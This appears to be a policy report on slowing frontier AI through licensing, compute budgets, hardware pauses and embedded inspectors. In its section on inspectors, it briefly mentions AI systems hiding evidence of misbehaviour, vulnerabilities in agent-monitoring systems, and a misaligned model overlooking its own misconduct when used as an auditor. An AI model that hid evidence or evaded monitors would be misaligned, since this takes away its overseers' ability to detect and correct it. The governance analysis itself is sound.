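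Fees could pay for more reviewers and clear the backlog, but that would also remove the limit the backlog accidentally places on how often new models are approved. Lawmakers who want a limit should therefore write a specific one into the law rather than rely on understaffing, because the agency's next annual budget could double the pace of approvals or stop them altogether.

### Objections to a licensing authority

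Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports criticism of Amodei's plan from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who argues that companies able to afford armies of lawyers would write the rules and shut out everyone else. Anthropic's size thresholds partly meet this objection by exempting most start-ups, but they don't help a challenger that has just crossed them. An application costing $50 million to prepare would take 10 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but 0.1 per cent for one earning $50 billion. A queue also protects the leaders, because their approved models stay on sale while the challenger waits. A shorter review for challengers catching up to an already approved level would reduce both problems.

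Le Pogam's other complaint is that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off. This is a serious objection to any system based on judgement. AI Futures Project admits that a hostile government could use risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, and that nobody could prove the assessor was biased. A cap on computation that applied equally to every company would leave much less room for this. Amodei would require a well-defined administrative process, and Anthropic's draft bill would leave the decision to a judge. Each protection also slows the government down when a model really is dangerous. Publishing the standard in advance, giving written reasons and allowing a fast appeal would probably cause the least delay.

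The evidence may be too weak to support a decision. Zvi doubts that lawmakers could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for SB 53 while keeping another for its own purposes. He also notes that the leading companies already test their models before release and use third-party testers, so requiring tests changes little unless a bad result has consequences. Under a licensing system, a developer with an unconvincing safety case would not get permission. Under Anthropic's draft bill, weak evidence would instead help the developer, because the government would have to prove the danger. But if nobody can write a convincing safety case for any advanced model, licensing would amount to an indefinite pause.

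An American regulator would probably also need clear authorization from Congress to license frontier AI. The Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that agencies need such authorization before making decisions of vast economic and political significance. AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require companies to slow down, but accepts that some of its own proposals may need approval from Congress.

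Developers could also challenge a licence on free-speech grounds. In 1999 a federal appeals panel treated encryption source code as speech and struck down a licensing rule for its export, but the court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place. Model weights are a harder case, because people don't read them to exchange ideas. If courts did treat publishing weights as speech, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, would matter a great deal. In it, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt judicial review, and put the burden of going to court on the censor. Anthropic's draft bill would fit those rules fairly well, but a long queue in which silence meant refusal would be hard to defend. Requiring permission to train a model or use it internally would probably be easier to defend than requiring permission to publish it, since training and internal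 use don't communicate anything to the public.

Some critics object that these proposals are too weak. Casar responded to Amodei's November outline by calling again for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. The reach of his bill depends on how it defines superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, the criteria include the ability to accelerate AI research, which today's models already have. If that criterion were enough on its own, the bill would ban many of today's frontier models instead of licensing them.

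### Evasion and penalties

If a licence were required only for release, a developer could use a new model internally without approval. Requiring permission for internal use closes that gap, provided the regulator learns that the model exists. A developer could also avoid applying by calling a new model an update. As with any rate limit, the remedy is to compare each version with the last one that passed review.

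A developer could also move training abroad. It would still need a licence to sell the model at home, so moving would gain it little commercially. But a foreign subsidiary could use an unapproved model for research and send home only its successor. The application should therefore list every model that helped build the one under review, wherever it ran, and the reviewer should refuse approval if the developer doesn't provide this full list. The rule would not reach a company that stopped both operating and selling in the country. The Sanders-Casar bill calls for international agreements partly for this reason.

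Penalties deter a company only if their expected cost exceeds the gain from breaking the rules. If an unlicensed generation is worth $5 billion and the chance of detection is one in four, the fine must be more than $20 billion. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is far less than that. The EU's maximum rate of 3 per cent of revenue would mean a $1.5 billion fine for a company with $50 billion in revenue, which is less than the gain even if detection were certain. Anthropic proposes penalties that are tied to global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations, but its summary doesn't give a percentage.

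Other penalties don't require setting a dollar value on the violation. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, a company could lose its authorization to operate and forfeit the assets involved, and decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would impose criminal penalties on employees who deploy unauthorized systems. Personal liability gives managers a reason to refuse an order that might benefit the company, though it might also discourage them from reporting an accidental breach. Lower penalties for people who promptly report a breach would make that less of a problem. A company would probably be deterred most by the prospect of losing permission to use the unlicensed model and anything built from it, because this would remove the lead it broke the rule to gain.

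## How would a computing budget per period work?

A compute budget caps how much computation a developer may use per period. Enforcing it is mostly a matter of counting computation, whereas a licensing authority has to judge whether the evidence for each model is good enough. Computation counts against the budget whether a developer improves its models through many small updates or a single large step.

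### What a budget could cap

Suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40 per cent of that speed. In a day of 86,400 seconds they perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore take about 145 days, and the company could complete about two and a half such runs a year. The example is close to current practice. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that training GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips.

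A regulator could limit this company in four ways:

| Subject of the limit | Example | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP per run | About 2.5 runs a year, as before |
| All research in a year | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP per year | One full-size run and no experiments, or smaller runs and some experiments |
| Research as a share of all computation | 5 per cent | 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year, so a full-size run takes about eight years |
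| Chips | 40,000 | A full-size run takes about a year, if the company does nothing else |

A cap on the size of each training run doesn't limit how often runs happen, so on its own it isn't a rate limit. A budget, strictly speaking, limits the total computation used over a period, such as a year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, suggested using a company's yearly computation or research spending to decide whether regulation should apply to it. A budget would cap that yearly amount.

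A limit set as a share of a developer's computation is easier to agree on than a fixed total, because the same percentage suits large and small companies, but the amount it allows grows with the company. Suppose a developer used half its chips for research before the rule and may now use 5 per cent. Its research computation falls tenfold, but if it doubles its stock of chips every year, its research computation will return to the old amount in a little over three years.

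A cap on chips prevents that growth. It also limits what a company could do if it openly broke the rules. The essay *AI breakout time* borrows this idea from the old nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having a bomb. With 40,000 chips, the company in the example would need a year to finish a forbidden run even if it used every chip, and the government would have that year to respond. If training methods became three times as efficient, the cap would have to fall to about 13,000 chips to preserve the year of warning.

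### Why a budget has to shrink

The same is true of any budget. If efficiency rises by a factor of a each year and the regulator wants effective compute to rise by no more than a factor of g, then

next year's budget = this year's budget × g/a

The regulator has to cut the physical budget to two thirds of its previous size each year to hold effective compute to an annual doubling while efficiency triples. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, the budget has to fall to one third. The table starts from a budget of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

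| Years from now | Growth in effective compute under a fixed budget, if efficiency triples yearly | The same, if it rises sixfold | Budget that allows only a yearly doubling, if efficiency triples (10²⁶ FLOP) | The same, if it rises sixfold (10²⁶ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 9 | 36 | 2.2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 27 | 216 | 1.5 | 0.19 |

If the regulator misjudges how fast efficiency improves, the limit will be too loose or too strict. Suppose it wants effective compute to double each year. If it plans for efficiency to triple annually and the true figure is six, effective compute grows fourfold a year (6 × 2/3), or 64-fold in three years instead of eightfold. If it plans for six and the true figure is three, effective compute doesn't grow at all, and the rate limit becomes an unintended cap. The budget would also slow the efficiency gains it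 is based on, since researchers use compute to test new methods and would find fewer of them with less.

AI Futures Project would have the government measure the capability of frontier models, including internal ones, and adjust the budget in response. That seems better than a schedule written into law years ahead. But each adjustment would come after capability had already risen, so the first budget needs some margin.

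Even a deep cut in computation may slow a developer less than it appears to. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computation needed for the last. If each step takes ten times as much, a company that gives up 90 per cent of its research computation falls one step behind, and if its chips and methods then improved as quickly as before, it would keep advancing at its old pace. In practice its methods would probably improve more slowly, because it could run fewer experiments. Even so, a single cut mostly delays progress, and only a budget that keeps tightening will keep the pace down.

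### A required split between activities

The most detailed domestic design comes from AI Futures Project. Under it, frontier companies would have to use at least 70 per cent of their computation to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for published safety research. They could also meet the safety requirement by donating computation to nonprofits. A company with 100,000 chips would have at most 5,000 left for everything else, including training, experiments and running its own AI researchers.

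The group assumes in its modelling that the safety research will also improve capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of the company's computation would, which doubles the effective research share to 10 per cent.

The proposal would phase in the 25 per cent safety minimum. It might begin at about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. With advance approval, companies could keep some code secret, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more, and the auditors, who would see the full records, would make sure that any progress in capabilities was still disclosed. The minimum would rise once the arrangement was producing safety research without too much capabilities research. Until then, the budget would be much looser than under the headline figures, because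 70 per cent for customers and 5 per cent for safety would leave 25 per cent for capabilities.

AI Futures Project also considers having auditors decide what counts as safety research and estimate how much the company would gain from applying the findings to its own models. This would keep more secrets inside the company, but the group thinks a regulator would find it very hard to distinguish safety research from other research.

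The group acknowledges that a constant share adds most of the delay while models are still relatively weak. It most wants to slow progress later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can do more of the safety research. A share that fell as capability rose would shift some of the delay to that later period.

As a stopgap, the government could raise the minimum share of computing for outside customers to 100 per cent. The company would then have to use every chip to serve customers or leave it idle, which amounts to a pause. The rule would need little preparation because nobody has to tell one kind of research from another, but it would stop safety experiments along with all other research.

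*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares this with a pause that keeps the safety work going. Let x be the share of computation for capability research, s the share for safety and i the share for customers, with a subscript 0 for the shares before the pause:

all customers: x = 0, s = 0, i = 1

pause with safety: x = 0, s = s₀ + x₀, i = i₀

If a company began with 50 per cent of its computing power for capabilities, 5 per cent for safety and 45 per cent for customers, the second rule would raise the safety share to 55 per cent, eleven times as much as before. Auditors would then have to verify that more than half of the company's chips were being used for safety research. Most companies could not quickly find enough good safety experiments to use that many chips, so they would be strongly tempted to relabel other work as safety research.

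### Two thresholds and a ban on research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence until they can be confident it is safe, has drafted a much stricter international limit. Under its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The coalition would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but not smaller ones.

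The company in the example could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours and 10²² in about four minutes. The agreement would therefore end frontier training but leave existing models in use. It sets no budget per period, because a developer could train any number of approved models below the upper limit. It would last, possibly for decades, until the members decided to lift it based on conditions such as a strong record of solving alignment problems.

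Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. This limit fits the thresholds well because 16 of the example's chips would need 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP but about five years to reach 10²⁴.

Better training methods would still make the upper limit less effective. If efficiency tripled every year, in less than six years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match what takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. With sixfold yearly gains, it would take three and a half years. The draft therefore also restricts research on AI algorithms, along with research that could make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would check that medium-sized runs used only approved methods, such as those on a published list. An unfamiliar technique would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

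Scher and colleagues think this is enforceable partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence, as they do for nuclear and chemical weapons research. Safe, narrow uses such as self-driving cars would be exempt. The drafters believe the draft would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but concede that advances in AI would weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist.

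### Replacing the chips

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", which would build the limit into the hardware. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. As the new chips became available, governments would phase out the old ones. The paper envisions a pause of about ten years, agreed to by both the United States and China.

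Designers could restrict a chip's ability to perform the operations that training requires and inference does not. They could also make chips that run only approved models, or build one model's architecture and weights into the circuits. In Mint, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, who both co-wrote the paper, and the economist Barry Eichengreen note that chips with a built-in model already exist but make little commercial sense while companies keep replacing their models. A pause would make these chips more attractive, because the built-in model would stay current for years.

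The plan is plausible because few companies can make advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists one maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, the Dutch company ASML, and three makers of high-bandwidth memory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. In the worst case, governments could stop production altogether.

*The Closing Window* (2026) says that chips customers already own are considerably harder to track than new production. They would also be slow to replace. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that new hardware usually takes years to design and make, and even longer to displace the old. Chips capable of training would therefore still be around for much of the decade, and the pause would depend on inspecting them.

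Methods could also improve a great deal in a decade. If efficiency tripled every year for ten years, it would rise about 59,000-fold, and a run that now needs 100,000 chips would need two. Progress would probably be much slower if researchers couldn't test their ideas at full scale, but even a doubling each year would bring the number down to about 100. Eichengreen and his co-authors acknowledge that how long a pause can be sustained depends on these gains. Governments therefore can't guarantee a ten-year pause by controlling only hardware, however well they enforce the controls.

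Reinforcement learning creates another difficulty because much of its computation is inference, in which the model attempts tasks. Inference-only chips could generate these attempts, and a smaller number of old chips could then do the training, which adjusts the weights. Chips that accept only approved models would make this harder, because every updated version would need approval before it could make the next round of attempts.

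### Ways to stretch a budget

A cap on single runs encourages developers to split them. A company limited to 10²⁴ FLOP per run could train a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP and later continue from the same weights with another 9 × 10²³. The rule therefore has to count all the computation behind a model, including the earlier runs it builds on. An annual total or a required split doesn't have this weakness, since ten small runs use as much of the budget as one run ten times the size.

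A developer could also split a run between places. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have already pretrained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. If slow connections caused no delay, a hundred clusters of 16 chips could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days. Such a run would still violate the threshold that Scher and colleagues propose, which applies to the whole run wherever it takes place, but visits to large data centres would not reveal it. The coalition would have to rely on informants and its records of where chips had gone.

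Companies could also stretch a budget by generating training data before the budget takes effect. AI Futures Project counts this among the biggest pitfalls of its all-customer pause, but answers that companies still could not do frontier training, so they could not use the data for that until the pause ended. Under a continuing split, however, a stockpile would help at once. Suppose a model takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and generating its training data with AI takes another 4 × 10²⁵. With an allowance of 6.3 × 10²⁵ a year, the company needs about 19 months for both, but less than a year if it already has the data. A better rule would count the computation used to generate the data against the budget when the company trains on it. Lawmakers could also leave only a short time between announcing the limit and enforcing it.

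Once the limit is in force, a company could ask another firm to generate training data with that firm's model. These requests would even count toward the 70 per cent for customers. AI Futures Project's ban on buying outside AI-generated data is meant to prevent this, and would also cover attempts at reinforcement-learning tasks that a contractor had carried out and graded. The ban would not cover data that someone gives away. Counting all AI-generated data against the budget, whether bought or free, would narrow this gap, though a developer that trains on web pages can't always know which ones a model wrote.

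The company might also keep what its models write for ordinary customers and train on that. AI Futures Project proposes a ban on training on customer data, which would extend to anything else the company keeps from serving customers. Auditors could enforce the ban by checking what goes into each training run, using a log of training data like the one *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes. A company would still need some customer records to detect misuse, so the rule should keep those records out of training rather than require their deletion.

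The simplest evasion is to count research as customer service. A company could list an internal team as a customer in its accounts, or a friendly contractor could use the company's models to run experiments for it. AI Futures Project would give auditors the same access as a privileged employee so they could check whether the customers were real. It thinks employee interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough if penalties were sufficiently harsh.

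Small errors matter a great deal because the research allowance is only 5 per cent. Dean and Larsen think a log of computing jobs could achieve an error of 6 per cent. A company that used its full allowance and hid more research within that error would raise its research share to 11 per cent, more than double the limit. A 20 per cent allowance would be easier to enforce, since the same error would let a company exceed it by less than a third. The company's total computing also has to include rented chips, or it could meet the required split in its own data centres and do its research in someone else's.

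### Ideas that need little computation

A computing budget cannot measure new ideas for training models. A researcher can test a new training method on a tiny model and then use it on a large one, as developers did with the Muon optimizer. A budget slows this research less than it slows large training runs, and may even encourage it, since efficiency becomes the only way to advance.

Restricting research is the obvious response, but chip monitoring can only partly support it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* concedes that inspectors can't rule out progress on algorithms in secret data centres. It also considers running classifiers over everything that AI models read and write, to catch anyone using them for forbidden research. Because a capable model can run on relatively few chips, this would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant clusters. Software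 would also have to screen every customer's conversations, a serious intrusion for a check that a few hidden chips could defeat.

The AI Futures Project's split includes no such ban, and the 5 per cent allowance would become more productive as AI models became better researchers. If each unit of computation produced ten times as much useful research, 5 per cent would produce as much as 50 per cent had before. This is another reason to set the allowance by measured capability.

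Like a training threshold, a training budget leaves out the computation a finished model uses to answer questions. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how repeated attempts, longer reasoning and software that coordinates several agents can give a model trained below 10²⁵ FLOP the abilities of a frontier model. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes 90 per cent at 22 attempts. Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognise the right answer, but in programming and mathematics a computer can often check it.

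*Beyond Training* therefore favours counting computation for both training and use. That seems right for a company's own research, which AI Futures Project's 5 per cent already includes. Counting customers' use as well would be much more disruptive, because the limit would then apply to the ordinary use that these proposals try to protect.

### What a budget costs legitimate users

Customers would notice little at first. When chip stocks fell in September 2026 after Amodei's call to pace the frontier, analysts told the Los Angeles Times that existing models could keep serving customers if development paused (*Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, 2026). Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis expected no material slowdown in growth. A 70 per cent minimum might lower prices, since companies would have to find customers for chips they had been using for research.

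The losses would come later, from better models that nobody had built. A patient whose disease a stronger model might have helped to cure is harmed, although the harm is hard to measure and doesn't appear in anyone's accounts.

Some limits would affect smaller developers sooner. A run of 10²² FLOP takes about 7,000 chip-hours in the example, or roughly $14,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. A university group with a modest grant could therefore need international approval for an experiment under Scher and colleagues' draft. AI Futures Project's split would not affect such a group, because it applies only to frontier companies.

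Limits on chips would have the widest effects outside frontier AI. If governments capped the supply of chips without saying who could buy them, prices would rise and the richest developers would probably outbid hospitals and universities. Inference-only chips would avoid some of that competition, but a hospital that wanted to adapt a model to its own records would still need chips that can train models. Eichengreen et al. suggest "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared, transparent work. They also warn that the companies whose models were approved at the start could become privileged monopolists, so governments might have to regulate their prices for as long as the pause lasted.

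## What can inspectors inside a company check?

Most breaches of a rate limit would happen on a company's own computers, where outsiders can't see them. A regulator in the company's home country can demand records, send inspectors and require staff to answer questions. The inspectors would need to establish:

- when the training of each model ended
- which models did which research
- how the company divided its computation
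- whether the model that assessors tested is the one in use

To check a waiting period, inspectors mainly need the dates and the research records. To check a compute budget, they mainly need to know how the company divided its computation. For a licence, they need to check whether the tested model matches the one in use and whether the developer gave the reviewer all the relevant evidence.

Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because AI companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. A rate limit partly avoids this problem, because a claim such as "No research job used model B before 1 March" is true or false even if nobody agrees on how dangerous model B is.

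### What each kind of evidence can prove

Matching the tested model to the one in use is mostly mechanical. The developer files the hash of the approved weights, and inspectors later pick servers at random and calculate the hash of whatever weights are running there. If a share f of the servers runs an unapproved model, the chance that n random checks find it at least once is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of a company's servers are running an undeclared model, inspectors who check 59 servers at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. If only 1 per cent are, they need to check 299. They also need a complete list of servers. Companies often run compressed copies of a model to save money, and these have different hashes from the original, so inspectors would have to repeat the compression to confirm which model a copy came from.

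Inspectors inside a company can also date undisclosed training runs. METR's November report on Anthropic covers three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, their training runs ended in July, August–September and September–October, respectively. Checking a 14-day wait would require the exact day each run ended, preferably from the training logs rather than the company's own account.

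Logs can be incomplete even when the company is honest. METR's *Updates* describes two exercises, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October, in which staff spent three weeks attacking the internal systems that monitor AI agents. They found new vulnerabilities both times. METR has also warned that AI systems could hide evidence of misbehaviour, and wants developers to protect the tools that record the systems' activity as security-critical infrastructure. An inspector should therefore have a separate copy of the logs that neither the company's engineers nor its AI agents can alter.

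| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Job logs | Which model ran, when and on how many chips | The real purpose of a job, and chips outside the log |
| Access logs | Which people and programs could use the weights | Ideas that people took from the model's answers |
| Tests on internal models | What a model can do | Models the company did not disclose |
| Interviews | Undeclared projects and the reasons for decisions | Exact quantities |
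| Whistleblowers' reports | Deliberate concealment | Breaches known to very few people |

Embedded evaluators can compare these kinds of evidence. If a job is logged as customer service but an engineer remembers it as an experiment, someone has to explain the difference. Hardware and cryptographic checks could add assurance, but AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors backed by government enforcement should be enough within one country.

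### The access that companies granted in 2026

METR's early work with developers gave it much less power. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's pilots with GPT-4 and Claude were not audits, because it worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. No one formally expected the findings to influence whether the models were deployed, either.

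Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that assessing a whole company periodically is much more promising than assessing a single model at release. Periodic assessment also suits a rate limit, because the limit has to cover unreleased models.

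On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, as it had promised in September. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, says that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar* (2026).

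METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. These exclusions may matter little for assessing alignment, but they would matter a great deal for checking a compute budget. Without customer data, METR would find it hard to confirm that work described as customer service was for real customers. Without the architecture, it couldn't independently calculate how much computation a training run should have taken, which depends on the number of active parameters. A regulator enforcing a compute budget would therefore need wider access than METR has.

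Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, for example, is doing a narrower review and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

In a separate project at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, METR examined how much AI was accelerating the company's research. It received data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the computation used for training, along with benchmark results for internal models and interviews with staff, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's report. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but according to its *Independent Assessment of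 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining what drove the speed-up could show others how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but not against showing it to a regulator bound to secrecy.

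METR has also used its access to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Even with access to a company's private evidence, an evaluator may be unable to determine whether a model has crossed a loosely defined threshold.

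OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research is to place a team of six inside the company for four months to investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR is to examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce has six weeks to review the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire is to study the internal workings of models during training. The assessors get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and training data, according to OpenAI's post, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

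As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, this falls well short of the employee-like access Altman promised in September. The assessors can't read the company's Slack messages and can talk only to certain staff, and Transluce can't publish results about models that remain internal. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. They could uncover serious faults in a model, but they were not designed to reveal whether OpenAI had used it too early.

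### Interviews and whistleblowers

Interviews are better for finding out that something happened than for measuring it. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, but an inspector who relied on the first could badly misjudge the pace of research. METR's May review had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and question framing.

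Whistleblowers are most useful when many people know about a breach. If each of those people has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is 87 per cent when 100 people know, but less than 10 per cent when five do. As AI takes over more of the research, a company will need fewer people to run a secret project, so whistleblowing will become a weaker check.

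Employees also have to feel safe talking to inspectors. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews. Under OpenAI's more restrictive agreement with Apollo, Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

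thezvi also reports criticism from three OpenAI safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had recently fired them, ostensibly for inappropriately sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety. They said the new arrangement would make it easy for the company to hide things. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more cautious with outside assessors.

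California's SB 53 protects employees from retaliation for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the act, but only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules training jobs would have to rely on general employment law. A law that sets a rate limit should protect anyone who reports a breach, including contractors, and let them report directly to the regulator.

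### Capability research or safety research?

Even with a complete log, an inspector can't tell whether an experiment was for safety, because much research makes a model both safer and more capable. Asking the researchers why they ran it doesn't help much, because they may sincerely have wanted both. What the company does with the result would be more informative, but the inspector can see that only after the experiment is over.

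AI Futures Project's publication rule, which the group credits to the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, is meant to make mislabelling unprofitable. Suppose a disguised capability experiment costs a company $10 million and produces a training technique worth $30 million if kept secret, for a gain of $20 million. If the company has to publish the technique and its rivals quickly adopt it, the remaining head start might be worth $3 million, so the company loses $7 million. Under the rule, the auditor only has to check that the company published everything, which is much easier than judging what the research was for.

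This works only if publication is prompt and complete enough for rivals to use the technique. A one-year delay could preserve most of the $30 million. A company could also choose experiments whose results help only its own models, so it would lose little by publishing them.

Publication also spreads any capability gain to every competitor. This removes the private advantage but may speed up the whole industry, including foreign companies that the limit doesn't bind. Partly for this reason, AI Futures Project would require publication of all AI research only under an international agreement. Under a purely American limit, the requirement would cover only safety research.

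Some safety work also loses value once it is public. A detailed account of how a monitor catches misbehaviour could help attackers get around it, and future models might learn from it too. Auditors could allow redactions, but they would then have to judge whether each secret protects safety or a commercial advantage. Publication therefore reduces the classification problem but does not remove it. AI Futures Project recommends a pilot in which companies reserve roughly 5 to 20 per cent of their computation for published safety work, because the details of the publication rule still need to be worked out.

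### AI research or ordinary software work?

A waiting period that bars a new model from AI research may still let it work on the company's other software, such as billing systems, apps and data-centre software. A model that makes the data-centre software faster may speed up every later training run without changing the training code.

AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to tell from a model's activity whether it is assisting AI research, which "seems doable with some iteration". One practical test would be whether the model's code ends up in a program that a training run uses. If it does, it counts as AI research, whichever team asked for it. The history of code changes would show this, even when researchers later borrow code from a product team. It would not show when a researcher had asked the model for advice and then written the code personally.

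The ban that annawang proposes on all internal use except safety testing would avoid this problem. It would delay harmless product work, but for a wait of 14 to 90 days that seems a reasonable trade for not having to classify every conversation. A nine-month wait would disrupt that work much more, and the exceptions would probably be worth the trouble.

### Who inspects the inspectors' work?

Companies currently choose their own evaluators, which gives evaluators a reason to avoid offending them. Payment is a less obvious problem for METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that donors fund METR and that it doesn't accept compensation for its evaluations, though developers provide access and free use of their models. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could probably afford to pay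 for computation that a company now provides free. Losing access would be worse, because METR couldn't do the evaluations without it.

thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, but the prospect of being bought by that company could create a similar conflict. Under a mandatory limit, the regulator could assign the inspectors and pay them from a levy on all frontier developers.

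Inspectors who work at several companies would hold secrets that rivals and foreign governments want. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models, and that in May they probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Inspectors could reduce the risk by examining the most valuable material only on each company's premises.

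Inspectors also have a lot to read. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their time keeping up. AI assistants could help, and AI Futures Project points out that inspectors could erase an assistant's memory after an audit, which would protect trade secrets better than a person's discretion.

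But even with an assistant, people would have plenty to check. Suppose a company's models handle a million tasks a day and break the rule in 1,000 of them. An assistant that catches 95 per cent of the breaches and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other tasks would produce 950 correct warnings and 9,990 false ones. The inspectors would also have to decide which model to use as the assistant. The audited company's newest model may be the most capable, but if it is misaligned it might overlook its own misconduct. An older model or a competitor's would be safer, even if it missed more.

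### Which tool is easiest to check?

| Tool | Ease of confirming compliance | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period with exemptions only for tests | High | People may pass on ideas from the tests |
| Waiting period that also exempts safety work | Moderate | Inspectors must classify the work |
| Budget for total computation | Moderate to high | The company may use chips outside the log |
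| Required split of computation | Low to moderate | Inspectors must classify work all year |
| Approval of each generation | High for the permission, low for the evidence behind it | The company may withhold bad results |

A waiting period is the easiest limit to check because it covers one model for a limited time. Inspectors can focus on who had access to the weights, and if only testers may use them, use by anyone else is a breach.

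A compute budget requires inspectors to account for every chip throughout the year. They can check the total compute against the company's hardware and electricity use, but checking how it was divided between categories of work is much harder, because moving work from one category to another doesn't change the total.

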